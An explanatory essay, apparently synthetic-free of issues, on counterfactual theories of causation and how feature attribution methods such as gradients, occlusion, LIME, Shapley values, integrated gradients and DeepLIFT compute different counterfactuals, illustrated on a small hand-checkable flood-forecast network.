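# Counterfactual difference-making and feature attribution for neural networks

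## What does it mean for an input to make a difference to a network's output?

Feature attribution methods explain the outputs of machine-learning models. Given an input and the output a model computed from it, an attribution method assigns each part of the input, called a feature, a number representing how much it contributed to the output. Features can be the pixels of an image, the words of a prompt or the entries on a loan application. Engineers use attributions to look for errors, and auditors use them to check whether a model relies on something it should ignore, such as an applicant's race. Most of the methods rest, explicitly or implicitly, on a counterfactual idea of causation: a feature contributed to the output if the output would have been different without it. Philosophers have known this idea since the eighteenth century. It is unusually easy to test on neural networks, but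 not easy to state precisely.

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple arithmetic units, whose numerical weights a training procedure has adjusted to fit examples. Given n features, a network computes a score f(x₁, …, xₙ), such as the probability of a diagnosis or the estimated price of a house. An attribution for one output is a vector of n scores, one for each feature, and it generally changes with the input. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) calls explanations of single predictions local and explanations of a model's behaviour over a whole dataset global. It shows that 26 existing methods, including several of the most widely used, all simulate the removal of features and record how the model's behaviour changes. The paper traces this approach to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the rule that if two cases agree in every circumstance but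 one, and the effect appears in only one of them, the circumstance in which they differ is the cause or part of it.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with three inputs, a, b and c, each of which is 0 or 1:

N = relu(a + b − 1) + c − relu(relu(a + b − 1) + c − 1)

The function relu, a standard component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into 0. Suppose that N forecasts whether a cellar will flood overnight. Input a is 1 if heavy rain is falling, b is 1 if the drain outside is blocked, and c is 1 if the water alarm in the cellar has sounded. The term relu(a + b − 1), or h for short, equals 1 only when a and b are both 1. Adding c to h would give 2 when all three inputs are 1, so the last term subtracts the extra 1. N therefore outputs 1 if c is 1 or if a and b are both 1, and 0 otherwise.

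| a | b | c | h | N | Inputs whose change alone would alter N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | c |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | c |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | a, c |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | c |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | b, c |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | c |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | a, b |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

On the night (1, 1, 0), it rains, the drain is blocked and the alarm is silent. N outputs 1, forecasting a flood. Without the rain, the input would have been (0, 1, 0), and without the blockage, it would have been (1, 0, 0). N outputs 0 on both. Changing the alarm input, c, gives (1, 1, 1), and N still outputs 1. The forecast therefore depended on the rain and the blocked drain but not on the alarm.

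### Lewis's test

David Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, turned this kind of reasoning into a theory. He started from a passage in which David Hume first defined a cause as an object followed by another, where similar objects are always followed by similar ones. Hume then added, as if rephrasing, that without the first object the second would never have existed. Lewis pointed out that these are two different proposals. The first reduces causation to regularity, which makes it hard to tell a genuine cause from a side effect that reliably accompanies it. Lewis built on the second, holding that a cause makes "a difference from what would have happened without it".

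Lewis defines an event E as causally dependent on a distinct event D if both occurred and E would not have occurred had D not occurred. The corresponding relation between a feature and an output is counterfactual dependence, which holds if the output would have been different if the feature's value had been different.

We cannot observe what would have happened, so Lewis needed a rule for when a counterfactual statement is true. He ranked possible worlds, meaning complete ways things might have gone, by their overall similarity to the actual world. Any two worlds can be compared, ties are allowed, and the actual world is closer to itself than any other world is. "If D had not occurred, E would not have occurred" is then true if some world that lacks both events is closer to the actual world than any world that lacks D but contains E. In other words, removing both events departs less from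 the facts than removing D and keeping E. Lewis did not say exactly how to weigh different kinds of similarity against each other, and he thought this vagueness belongs to causation itself.

For N, the closest world seems obvious only because a has two values, so we change a from 1 to 0, leave b and c alone, and redo the arithmetic. For a pixel with brightness 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, the smallest change is to 199 or 201, which will rarely move an image classifier's output noticeably. On a literal reading of the closest-world rule, hardly any pixel would ever be a cause of anything. Lewis's later view avoids this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), he held that to suppose a cause absent is to imagine it "completely and cleanly excised from history", with no approximation of it left behind. That works tolerably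 well for a gunshot, but a pixel always has some brightness, and making it black doesn't remove it any more than making it grey does.

Lewis held that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary, since a cause can work through a chain of intermediate events even when the last event does not depend on the first. He also declined to single out "the" cause of an event from among its many causes. By his test, the rain and the blocked drain are both causes on the night (1, 1, 0), with no ranking between them. An attribution method also has to assign amounts, which a yes-or-no test does not provide.

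### Interventions and structural causal models

A second way of making counterfactuals precise dispenses with similarity between worlds. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave it its standard form in 2000, and the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock used it to say what causal claims mean. It begins with a structural causal model, a set of variables with one equation for each, which states how the other variables determine its value. On the night (1, 1, 0), N is such a model:

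- a = 1, b = 1, c = 0
- h = relu(a + b − 1)
- N = h + c − relu(h + c − 1)

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it. We replace the variable's equation with that value, keep every other equation, and recompute. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, a variable Y counterfactually depends on X in a model if intervening to set X to at least one other value would change the value of Y.

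The hidden unit h shows why the other equations have to be left unchanged. Suppose someone sets h to 0 on the night (1, 1, 0). This removes only the link from a and b to h, so both inputs keep the value 1, and N falls to 0. We therefore can't reason backwards that either the rain or the blockage would have been missing, even though in ordinary operation h cannot be 0 while a and b are both 1. Lewis ruled out the same backward reasoning differently, because his closest worlds normally match the actual past until just before the change.

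*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines interventions on neural networks in this same way, by replacing the mechanism for a variable with a constant function. Causal models in other fields can be wrong about the systems they describe, as when an economist's equations are mistaken hypotheses about an economy. The equations of N avoid this problem because they are the program that computes N.

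Interventions also yield amounts. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal work on networks, start from Lewis's definition and measure the effect of a variable z on an output score m, for a given input x, as

m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where z₁ is the value that z actually has, z₂ is some alternative, and "do" marks an intervention. Their survey is mainly about units inside the network, but the formula fits input features equally well. On (1, 1, 0), with 0 and 1 as each other's alternatives, the effect of a is 1 − 0 = 1, the effect of b is also 1, and the effect of c is 1 − 1 = 0. The vector (1, 1, 0) is already a feature attribution, about the simplest there is.

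### One output or many

A causal claim can be about one event, such as "the rain caused tonight's flood forecast", or about a population of events, such as "rain causes flood forecasts" or "smoking causes cancer". Lewis meant his analysis only for particular cases, and he noted that it is hard to say which statement about particular cases a causal generalisation amounts to.

The average effect of a on N's output in a population of inputs is the mean, over those inputs, of the output with a set to 1 minus the output with a set to 0. This difference is 1 where b = 1 and c = 0, and 0 everywhere else, so the average effect of rain is the share of cellars with a blocked drain and a silent alarm. If all four combinations of b and c are equally common, that share is 1/4. In a town where 5 cellars in 100 have a blocked drain and a silent alarm, it is 0.05, and someone summarizing N's behaviour there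 could reasonably call rain a minor factor. But for any of those five cellars on a wet night, the forecast is 1 and would have been 0 without rain.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that research on language models often blurs this line. They sort claims by Pearl's ladder of causation, whose rungs are associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. Their running example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. A researcher who alters the numbers inside a network over many prompts, and finds that refusals become more frequent, has evidence about the rate of refusal under the tested conditions. It is a separate question whether the same change would have produced a refusal on a particular prompt where a user had already tricked the model into complying. The answer holds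 for that one run, and Joshi and colleagues add that extending it to other inputs requires a structural model.

### What running the network settles

In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both taking and not taking a drug at the same moment. Trials compare groups instead, which gives average effects but usually not the effect on a single patient. With a neural network, anyone with access to N can run it on (1, 1, 0) and then on (0, 1, 0), and so observe both sides of the counterfactual comparison. Geiger and colleagues contrast networks in this respect with weather, brains and economies, because researchers can measure and change every small part of a network exactly.

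The advantage holds only if the weights stay the same between runs, the computation contains no random step, and the investigator is free to query the model. A chatbot that picks its words at random fails the second condition, but the investigator can often avoid this problem by recording the probability of a word instead of the word picked.

Joshi and colleagues are more pessimistic, holding that claims about what a model would have output for the same prompt under an unobserved intervention remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too strong for raw inputs, since an investigator can carry out the intervention and observe the output. Their worry is more convincing for the human concepts that researchers read into a network's internal numbers. They point out that if sentiment and topic always change together in the available texts, a method that learns from those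 texts cannot separate the two. A similar problem arises at the input when someone claims that a prompt's angry tone caused the answer, because there is no obvious way to delete the tone and keep everything else.

Even for raw inputs, being able to run any intervention does not by itself explain a network's output. Geiger and colleagues remark that in one obvious sense the low-level causal facts about a deep network are already known, because its weights and functions specify every step. N has only seven alternatives to any given input, and the table above lists all the results. But a colour image 224 pixels square consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so no one will ever run more than a tiny fraction of the alternatives to it. Any attribution covers only a small selection of comparisons, which someone has to choose.

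### Contrast class, reference class and foil

The contrast class is the set of alternative values with which a feature's actual value is compared. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, observe that asking how far each feature is responsible for an output makes no sense until one specifies what the input should have been instead. Suppose that a measures rain intensity and can be any number. On the night (1, 1, 0), lowering a to 0 lowers N to 0, and lowering a to 0.5 lowers N to 0.5. Raising a to 2 leaves N at 1, because h rises to 2 and the last term subtracts 1. The rain therefore makes a difference to the forecast compared with a dry night, but not compared with a cloudburst.

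*Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) defines a counterfactual cause of a classification as a feature paired with a replacement value that would reverse the outcome if all other values stayed the same. To score the feature alone, the method draws the replacement value at random and takes the expected change in the outcome. If one of ten equally likely values would reverse the decision, the feature scores 0.1. Giving that value a different probability would change the score, even with the same model and input. In practice, the source of the replacement value varies widely, and Mueller and colleagues list inputs with the opposite answer, averages over many inputs, and zero.

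Everyday causal claims can also leave the alternative unstated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Suzy, who steals a coconut cake, eats it, and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. She would have stayed well if she had left the shop with nothing, but she would still have fallen ill if she had paid for the cake. Whether the theft caused the illness seems to depend on which alternative one has in mind.

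The reference class is the set of contexts, meaning values of the other features, across which one assesses a feature's effect. Lewis's test, applied to a single input, uses only the actual context. For a on (1, 1, 0), that context is b = 1 and c = 0, the only one of the four in which a matters to N. Averaged over each feature's four contexts, the effect of a is 1/4 and the effect of c is 3/4. Some philosophers would reject averaging and require a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every context, a requirement known as contextual unanimity. Using only the actual context can also fail to identify any cause. On (1, 1, 1) the output is overdetermined, because the alarm is enough to produce it and so are the rain and the blockage together, so no single change has any effect. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* accepts that some inputs have no counterfactual cause.

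The foil is the alternative output in a question of the form "why this output rather than that one". N has only two outputs on its binary inputs, so the foil for 1 is always 0. An image classifier computes a score for each of many labels. Visible wheels may raise its scores for "lorry" and "bus" by 2 each. The wheels then make a difference to the lorry score but not to its lead over the bus score. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer treats contrasts in both cause and effect as part of causation itself, so a full causal claim has four places, in which one thing rather than another caused one outcome rather than another.

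Covert and colleagues also describe methods by three choices, but theirs are how a method removes features, which behaviour of the model it analyses, and how it summarises each feature's influence. The removal choice includes the contrast class, since a method may insert a neutral value, average over a distribution of values, or train separate models that lack the feature. It also affects the reference class, because a method that removes several features at once has to replace all of them. The summary choice determines most of the rest of the reference class, such as whether a method removes one feature from the full input or averages over many subsets. The behaviour analysed is a broader notion than the foil, because it can be the model's error as well as its output.

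Differences in these choices can make two correct explanations of the same output look contradictory. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) compares attributions with counterfactual explanations, which present a changed input that would have received a different outcome. According to the paper, both address whether, and to what extent, a feature is a cause of the prediction. Yet a high attribution does not imply that changing the feature is necessary or sufficient for another outcome. In N, c has the largest average effect over all contexts, 3/4, but on (1, 1, 0) changing c leaves the forecast the same, while changing a, whose average effect is 1/4, reverses it.

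### The forecast and the flood

The effect discussed so far is N's output, but people who ask for explanations often want to know about the cellar itself. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the true features of an object from the corresponding inputs to the algorithm. The two normally have the same values, but an intervention can change the inputs without changing the object. When Janzing and colleagues call the inputs causes of the output, they mean only the causal relations inside this technical system. In the world, the causal direction may even be reversed, since the thing a model predicts may be a cause of the features used to predict it.

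The water alarm is a case of this kind. Suppose that on a dry night, with a clear drain, a pipe bursts. Water begins to collect, the alarm sounds, and N receives (0, 0, 1) and forecasts a flood. If c had been 0, the forecast would have been 0, so c caused the forecast, and on this input it is the only cause. The alarm did not cause the flood. If the householder had disconnected it, N would have forecast a dry cellar, but the water would still have risen. The burst pipe caused the flood, but it is not one of N's inputs, so no attribution method can give it a score.

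Even if N were right every night of the year, the alarm would still have no influence on the water. A high score for c is the correct answer to why N issued a warning, and it might prompt a useful check that the alarm works. But preventing floods requires evidence about cellars, from experiments or from data with a defensible causal model, and an attribution for N can at most suggest what to investigate.

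## Which counterfactual does each attribution method compute?

The main attribution methods differ in which changed inputs they consider and in how they turn the resulting outputs into scores. Each method is simple enough to work through by hand for N's forecast on the night (1, 1, 0), which had heavy rain, a blocked drain and a silent alarm. Several methods need a baseline, one complete input that stands for the absence of the features. Here the baseline is (0, 0, 0), a dry night with a clear drain and a silent alarm, though a different one could change the scores. N outputs 1 on (1, 1, 0) and 0 on the baseline.

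### The gradient

In a linear model, a feature's coefficient is the amount the output changes per unit of that feature. In a network, this rate can vary with the input, and the gradient gives the rate for each feature at a given input while the other features stay the same. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls gradients a natural analogue of linear coefficients and credits papers from 2010 and 2013 with using them for attribution. Each rate compares the actual input with one that differs by an infinitesimal amount in a single feature, so the gradient needs no baseline. It is a guide to larger changes only if the network is close to linear over the whole range of the change.

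N has a kink at (1, 1, 0). Lowering the rain from 1 to 0.9 lowers the output to 0.9, but raising it to 1.1 leaves the output at 1, so no single slope fits both directions. Software sets the slope of relu at 0 by convention, usually to 0. The last term of N then drops out of the calculation, and the scores are (1, 1, 1). The alarm gets the same score as the rain, although changing c from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 1. The alarm's slope is correct only for lowering c below 0, which is impossible because the alarm is already silent at 0.

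We can also write N as 1 − relu(1 − h − c), which has the same output for all values of a, b and c. With the same slope for relu at 0, the gradient at (1, 1, 0) is now (0, 0, 0). Inputs rarely fall exactly on a kink when features vary continuously, but inputs made of zeros and ones can easily do so.

Flat regions are a more common problem. Suppose a cloudburst raises a to 2, so that the input is (2, 1, 0). N still outputs 1, and small changes to any feature don't affect the output, so the gradient is (0, 0, 0). Yet without rain the output would have been 0. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same point with the network 1 − relu(1 − x), whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2 and whose gradient at 2 is 0. A popular variant multiplies each feature's gradient by its value. This gives (1, 1, 0) on the original night, but the result is still 0 wherever the gradient is 0.

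### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion replaces one feature, leaves the rest at their actual values, and measures how far the output falls. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it for image classifiers in 2014. With zeros as replacements, it gives (1, 1, 0), which matches the effects of single interventions on N. This time the alarm scores 0 because its value already equals the replacement, so it would score 0 here however N used the alarm.

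The scores (1, 1, 0) add up to 2, but the output is only 1 higher than on the baseline, so the scores can't be read as shares of the forecast. Both counterfactuals are still true, since removing either the rain or the blockage would remove the flood forecast. Adding one feature at a time to the baseline instead gives (0, 0, 0), because neither rain nor a blockage produces a flood forecast by itself.

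LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) runs the network on many altered copies of the input, which keep different combinations of features and replace the rest. It then fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which features a copy kept, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes this model as capturing the network's behaviour near a single sample.

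Write v(S) for the network's output when the features in a set S keep their actual values and all others take their replacements. LIME chooses b₀ and the scores bᵢ to minimise

Σ_S π(S) × (b₀ + Σ_{i∈S} bᵢ − v(S))² + Ω

Here π(S) is the weight of a copy and Ω is a penalty on complicated explanations, often one that pushes small coefficients to 0. If we leave out the penalty and again use zeros as replacements, the weights decide the scores for N:

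- With equal weights for all copies, LIME gives (1/2, 1/2, 0).
- If the weight halves with each feature replaced, it gives (2/3, 2/3, 0).
- If only copies with at most one replaced feature count, it gives (1, 1, 0), the same as occlusion.

The rain changes the output by 1 in copies that keep the blockage and by 0 in the others. With equal or halving weights, the rain's score is the weighted share of copies that keep the blockage. If we ignore copies with more than one replaced feature, the only copy without rain keeps the blockage, so the rain scores 1. A LIME score therefore summarizes many counterfactuals, and how local it is depends on how the copies are weighted, which the user may never have checked.

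The replacement also varies with the type of data. For images, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes LIME as replacing a patch with an average of neighbouring pixels. For tables, Covert and colleagues report that LIME draws a discrete feature's replacement from the feature's other values. In N, this flips the feature, so replacing the silent alarm makes it sound. With equal weights, the scores then become (1/4, 1/4, −3/4), and the alarm's silence counts heavily against a flood.

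### Shapley values

Suppose we start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time. The contribution of a feature is the change in output when its turn comes, which depends on the features already switched. The Shapley value averages this contribution over all possible orders. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. For n features forming the set F, it is

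φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of the n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i.

N has three features, which can be added in six orders. The rain adds 1 in the three orders where it comes after the blockage and 0 in the other three, so its Shapley value is 1/2. The blockage also gets 1/2, and the alarm gets 0. The formula gives the same value for the rain, because only the sets {b} and {b, c} give a difference of 1, and their weights, 1/6 and 1/3, sum to 1/2.

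The score of 1/2 is an average of 0 and 1, and no single comparison in the calculation gives a difference of 1/2. Without the rain, the forecast would have been 0, so it is a mistake to infer from the score that it would have been 0.5.

The calculation needs the output for every subset of features, 2ⁿ in all. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, n is 10,000, so practical methods sample orders or subsets. Lundberg and Lee found another shortcut. LIME's regression yields exactly the Shapley values if Ω is 0 and the weights are

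π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the linear model to match the network on both the baseline and the actual input. LIME with equal weights doesn't guarantee this. Its scores for N are also (1/2, 1/2, 0), but the fitted model predicts 3/4 on (1, 1, 0) and −1/4 on the baseline.

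Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values as Shapley values computed from a model's expected output given the features in S. Replacing the features outside S with fixed values only approximates this expectation, and the results can differ when features depend on one another.

### Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, moves all features together. It follows the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, adds up the slopes for each feature along the way, and multiplies the total by the distance that the feature travels:

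IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input to N goes from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0) through the points (α, α, 0). Until α reaches 1/2, a + b is below 1 and the output stays at 0. After that, the output is 2α − 1, and the slopes for a and b are both 1. Each slope therefore integrates to 1/2, and since both features change by 1, each scores 1/2. The slope for the alarm is 1 along the whole line, but the alarm's value doesn't change, so it scores 0, whereas the plain gradient wrongly gave it credit.

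A computer approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. With five equal steps, the method would give the rain and the blockage 0.6 each. The total of 1.2 is more than the actual rise of 1, so more steps are needed.

The Shapley value can also be described in terms of paths from the baseline to the input. Each order gives a path that changes one feature completely before changing the next, whereas integrated gradients follows the straight line between the two points. The two methods agree on (1, 1, 0) but differ on the night of the cloudburst, (2, 1, 0). Rain of intensity 2 produces a flood forecast even with a clear drain, and a blocked drain without rain produces none, so the blockage adds nothing in either order and the Shapley values are (1, 0, 0). Integrated gradients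 gives (2/3, 1/3, 0) because its line passes through nights such as (1, 0.5, 0), with moderate rain and a half-blocked drain, on which a little more blockage would have raised the output.

The score of 1/3 is misleading for a householder who wants to know whether clearing the drain would have prevented the warning. It is more useful to an engineer studying how N responds between the two extremes. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the function is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is smaller along the entire line, while the Shapley method gives each 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

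DeepLIFT also compares the input with a baseline, which *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) calls a reference. It compares each unit's state under the actual input with its state under the reference, rather than following a line between the two inputs. In the simpler version, a unit's slope is the difference in its output divided by the difference in its input. DeepLIFT multiplies these slopes in a single backward pass from the output to the features.

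The first relu in N has input 1 and output 1 on the actual night, and input −1 and output 0 on the baseline, so its slope over that interval is 1/2. The second relu outputs 0 both times, so its slope is 0. DeepLIFT therefore also gives (1/2, 1/2, 0). Because DeepLIFT computes slopes over a finite interval, it can give a feature a non-zero score even where the gradient is zero.

### Removal, output and summary

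The three choices in Covert and colleagues' scheme (removal, model behaviour and summary) let us compare the methods. The scheme covers only methods that remove whole features, so it excludes the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The same three choices apply to these methods if we broaden "remove" to "change".

| Method | Change to the input | Output tracked | Summary | Scores on (1, 1, 0) | Sum |
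|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One feature, by an infinitesimal amount | Prediction | Slope at the input | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Occlusion | One feature set to 0 | Prediction | One difference per feature | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| LIME, equal weights | Every subset of features set to 0 | Prediction | Coefficients of a linear fit | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1 |
| Shapley value | Every subset of features set to 0 | Prediction | Average over all orders | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1 |
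| Integrated gradients | All features moved along a line from 0 | Prediction | Slopes added up along the line | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | All features compared with 0 at once | Prediction | Finite slopes, unit by unit | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1 |
| Permutation test | One feature shuffled across a dataset | Error over the dataset | One difference per feature | Not defined for one input | – |

The permutation test measures how much worse a model performs when it receives the wrong values of a feature, not why it gave a particular output. Error can also be attributed for a single input. LossSHAP, a variant of SHAP, divides the prediction error among the features instead of the prediction. If the cellar stays dry on (1, 1, 0), the rain and the blockage raised the forecast but made it less accurate, so their LossSHAP scores have the opposite sign from their SHAP scores.

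The three choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues recombined them to build and compare more than 60 new methods. When two attributions conflict, comparing the methods choice by choice is a practical way to find where they differ. Occlusion and Prediction Difference Analysis, for example, both remove one feature at a time and track the prediction, but Occlusion replaces the feature with zeros, while Prediction Difference Analysis averages over values that are plausible given the other features.

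The scheme also reveals incomplete removals. Some image methods remove a region by blurring it, but Covert and colleagues point out that a large object such as a mountain remains visible after blurring, so the resulting score does not measure what the network would have done without the mountain.

Attribution methods often disagree outside toy examples. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction (cited in Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). That is much less agreement than one would expect if the methods were all noisy measurements of one quantity.

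### Completeness and the other axioms

An attribution is complete if its scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

Shapley values sum to the total change in the output between the baseline and the input. The changes from adding features one at a time sum to this total in any order, so their average over orders does too. Integrated gradients have the same property by the fundamental theorem of calculus, since integrating a function's slope along a path gives the difference between its values at the two ends. DeepLIFT has the property by construction. Occlusion and the gradient do not have it.

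Completeness lets each attribution be read as a share of the total. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes it as grounding the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions. In a chemistry application, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46 per cent of a network's prediction for one molecule and all other pairs −3 per cent. Occlusion scores can't be read as shares in this way because they can add up to twice the total, as they do for N.

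But completeness constrains only the total. Giving the rain 1 and the blockage 0 on (1, 1, 0) would satisfy it, as would 100 and −99. Researchers therefore impose further requirements, which they call axioms:

- **Dummy:** a feature on which the function does not depend scores 0.
- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score.
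- **Symmetry:** two features with interchangeable roles and equal values in both the input and the baseline get equal scores.
- **Linearity:** the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of the scores for each model.
- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.

Not every attribution method satisfies these conditions. RISE, a method for images, keeps or removes features at random and scores each feature by the average output over the copies that keep it. On (1, 1, 0), keeping each feature with probability 1/2 and replacing the others with zeros, it gives (1/2, 1/2, 1/4). The alarm gets 1/4 although removing it never changes the output, because RISE does not subtract the average output for copies without the alarm. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) mentions a practical reason for linearity,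 which is that when several models vote in an ensemble, we would like the attribution for the vote to combine the attributions for the individual models.

DeepLIFT fails implementation invariance, meaning it can give different attributions for networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with relu(relu(x₁) − 1 − relu(x₂)) and relu(relu(x₁ − 1) − relu(x₂)), which have equal outputs for all inputs. At (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), both output 1, but DeepLIFT's simpler rule gives (3/2, −1/2) for the first and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated gradients gives (3/2, −1/2) for both. A counterfactual about inputs and outputs is the same for the two networks, so at least one of the DeepLIFT attributions must also depend on how the function is implemented.

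Even a method that satisfies implementation invariance can give different scores to two networks that agree on every input that occurs. If we replace h in N with relu(a + 2b − 2), the new network agrees with N on all eight combinations of zeros and ones, and the occlusion and Shapley values for (1, 1, 0) stay the same. But integrated gradients now gives the rain 1/3 and the blockage 2/3, because the networks differ on values between 0 and 1. If the sensors only report 0 or 1, the difference in scores comes entirely from inputs that never occur.

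The two leading methods, Shapley values and integrated gradients, each have a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that assign a number to each feature and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three properties: completeness (which they call local accuracy), a score of 0 for missing features, and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same in every combination of the other features, the feature's score does not fall. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the only symmetry-preserving method based on a single path. They add that other methods, including Shapley's, can satisfy the same axioms by averaging over several paths.

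The theorems explain why the two methods agree on the input (1, 1, 0). The alarm has the same value in the input and the baseline, so both methods score it 0. The rain and the blockage are symmetric, so they must split the total of 1 equally, giving (1/2, 1/2, 0). The agreement therefore doesn't independently confirm that the scores are right. When the symmetry is gone, as in the cloudburst, the methods give different scores, and Lundberg and Lee's theorem allows only 0 for the blockage.

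Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That is reasonable for questions about how to divide credit. But what would have happened without the blockage doesn't depend on preference, and a user can find out by running N on (2, 0, 0).

### Attention weights and relevance propagation

Some popular scores, such as attention weights, involve no stated alternative to the input. Many language models contain attention layers, which combine information from different words using weights that add up to 1. A word's attention weight is not a reliable measure of its importance. For example, suppose a layer gives two words weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the numbers it combines are 0 for the first word and 5 for the second. The result is 0.5, all of which comes from the word with the smaller weight.

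Sundararajan and colleagues object that a word can also influence the output by routes other than attention. They consider an older type of language network that also carries information forward in an internal memory. Looking only at attention misses any influence that passes through this memory.

Attention weights are real quantities in the network's computation, and an engineer can intervene on them. Setting a weight to 0 and recomputing the output gives a well-defined counterfactual about one link inside the network. The causal evidence is the resulting change in the output, which may be large for a small weight or zero for a large one. The weight by itself describes how the layer mixed its inputs on that occasion.

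Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the network's output backwards through its layers. Each unit divides the "relevance" it receives among the units that feed into it, using a rule that conserves the total, until all of it reaches the input features. The rule does not specify an alternative input to compare with the actual one.

Lundberg and Lee offer a way to supply the missing contrast. Following the DeepLIFT paper, they treat LRP as DeepLIFT with the reference value of every unit in the network fixed at 0. But there may be no input that produces such a state. In the version of N written as 1 − relu(1 − h − c), the outer relu is 1 whenever h and c are both 0, so the comparison is with a state that no weather or alarm could bring about, in which a, b, c, h and the outer relu are all 0.

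The defence works better for relu networks without constant terms, such as the −1 in N. Sarpong and Commey note that in these networks a common LRP rule gives the same scores as gradient times input. Doubling the whole input also doubles the output, and the slopes stay the same along the line from zero to the input. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline therefore gives the same scores too, so this LRP rule computes the same counterfactual. In other networks, a high relevance score is at best a reason to change the feature and see what happens.

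Sarpong and Commey go much further, holding that most attribution methods, including all those based on gradients, compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Their claim is right about the step from N's forecast to the flood, and about methods that fill in missing features from correlations in the data. It seems too broad for occlusion or for Shapley values with a fixed baseline when the question is about the network's own output. These methods set inputs to chosen values and run the network, and Sarpong and Commey themselves call replacing absent features in this way a hard intervention.

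### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Most of these methods date from 2013 to 2017 and are still the standard ones. Sarpong and Commey's survey, which draws on 105 works and a literature search from early 2025, is organised around Shapley methods, path methods such as integrated gradients, gradient and backpropagation methods, and perturbation methods such as LIME and occlusion. It also covers Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to make a coarse heat map of an image. The survey does not measure usage, so it is better evidence of what researchers study than of what companies use.

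Researchers are still developing integrated gradients. In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) describe gradient-based attribution as widely adopted and list more than half a dozen variants that replace the straight-line path. One changes features with small slopes first, and another passes through progressively blurred versions of an image.

Their own method also replaces the usual baseline, a black square. It starts from the actual image and changes it step by step, adding up the gradients along the way, and aims for an image for which the network assigns equal probability to every class. If the changes stop short of that point, the scores add up to the difference in the network's output between the actual image and the last one reached. In tests on six image classifiers, the method improved most clearly on one measure of quality and was competitive on the others.

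## How does the choice of baseline change the attribution?

Some philosophers hold that a causal claim is incomplete unless it specifies the alternative to the cause. Christopher Hitchcock defended this view in *Farewell to Binary Causation* (1996). For example, smoking one pack a day raises the risk of lung cancer compared with not smoking, but lowers it compared with smoking three packs. So we can't say whether a pack a day promotes or prevents cancer without specifying what the smoker would have done instead. Jonathan Schaffer's four-place account of causation in *Contrastive Causation* (2005) also requires an alternative to the cause.

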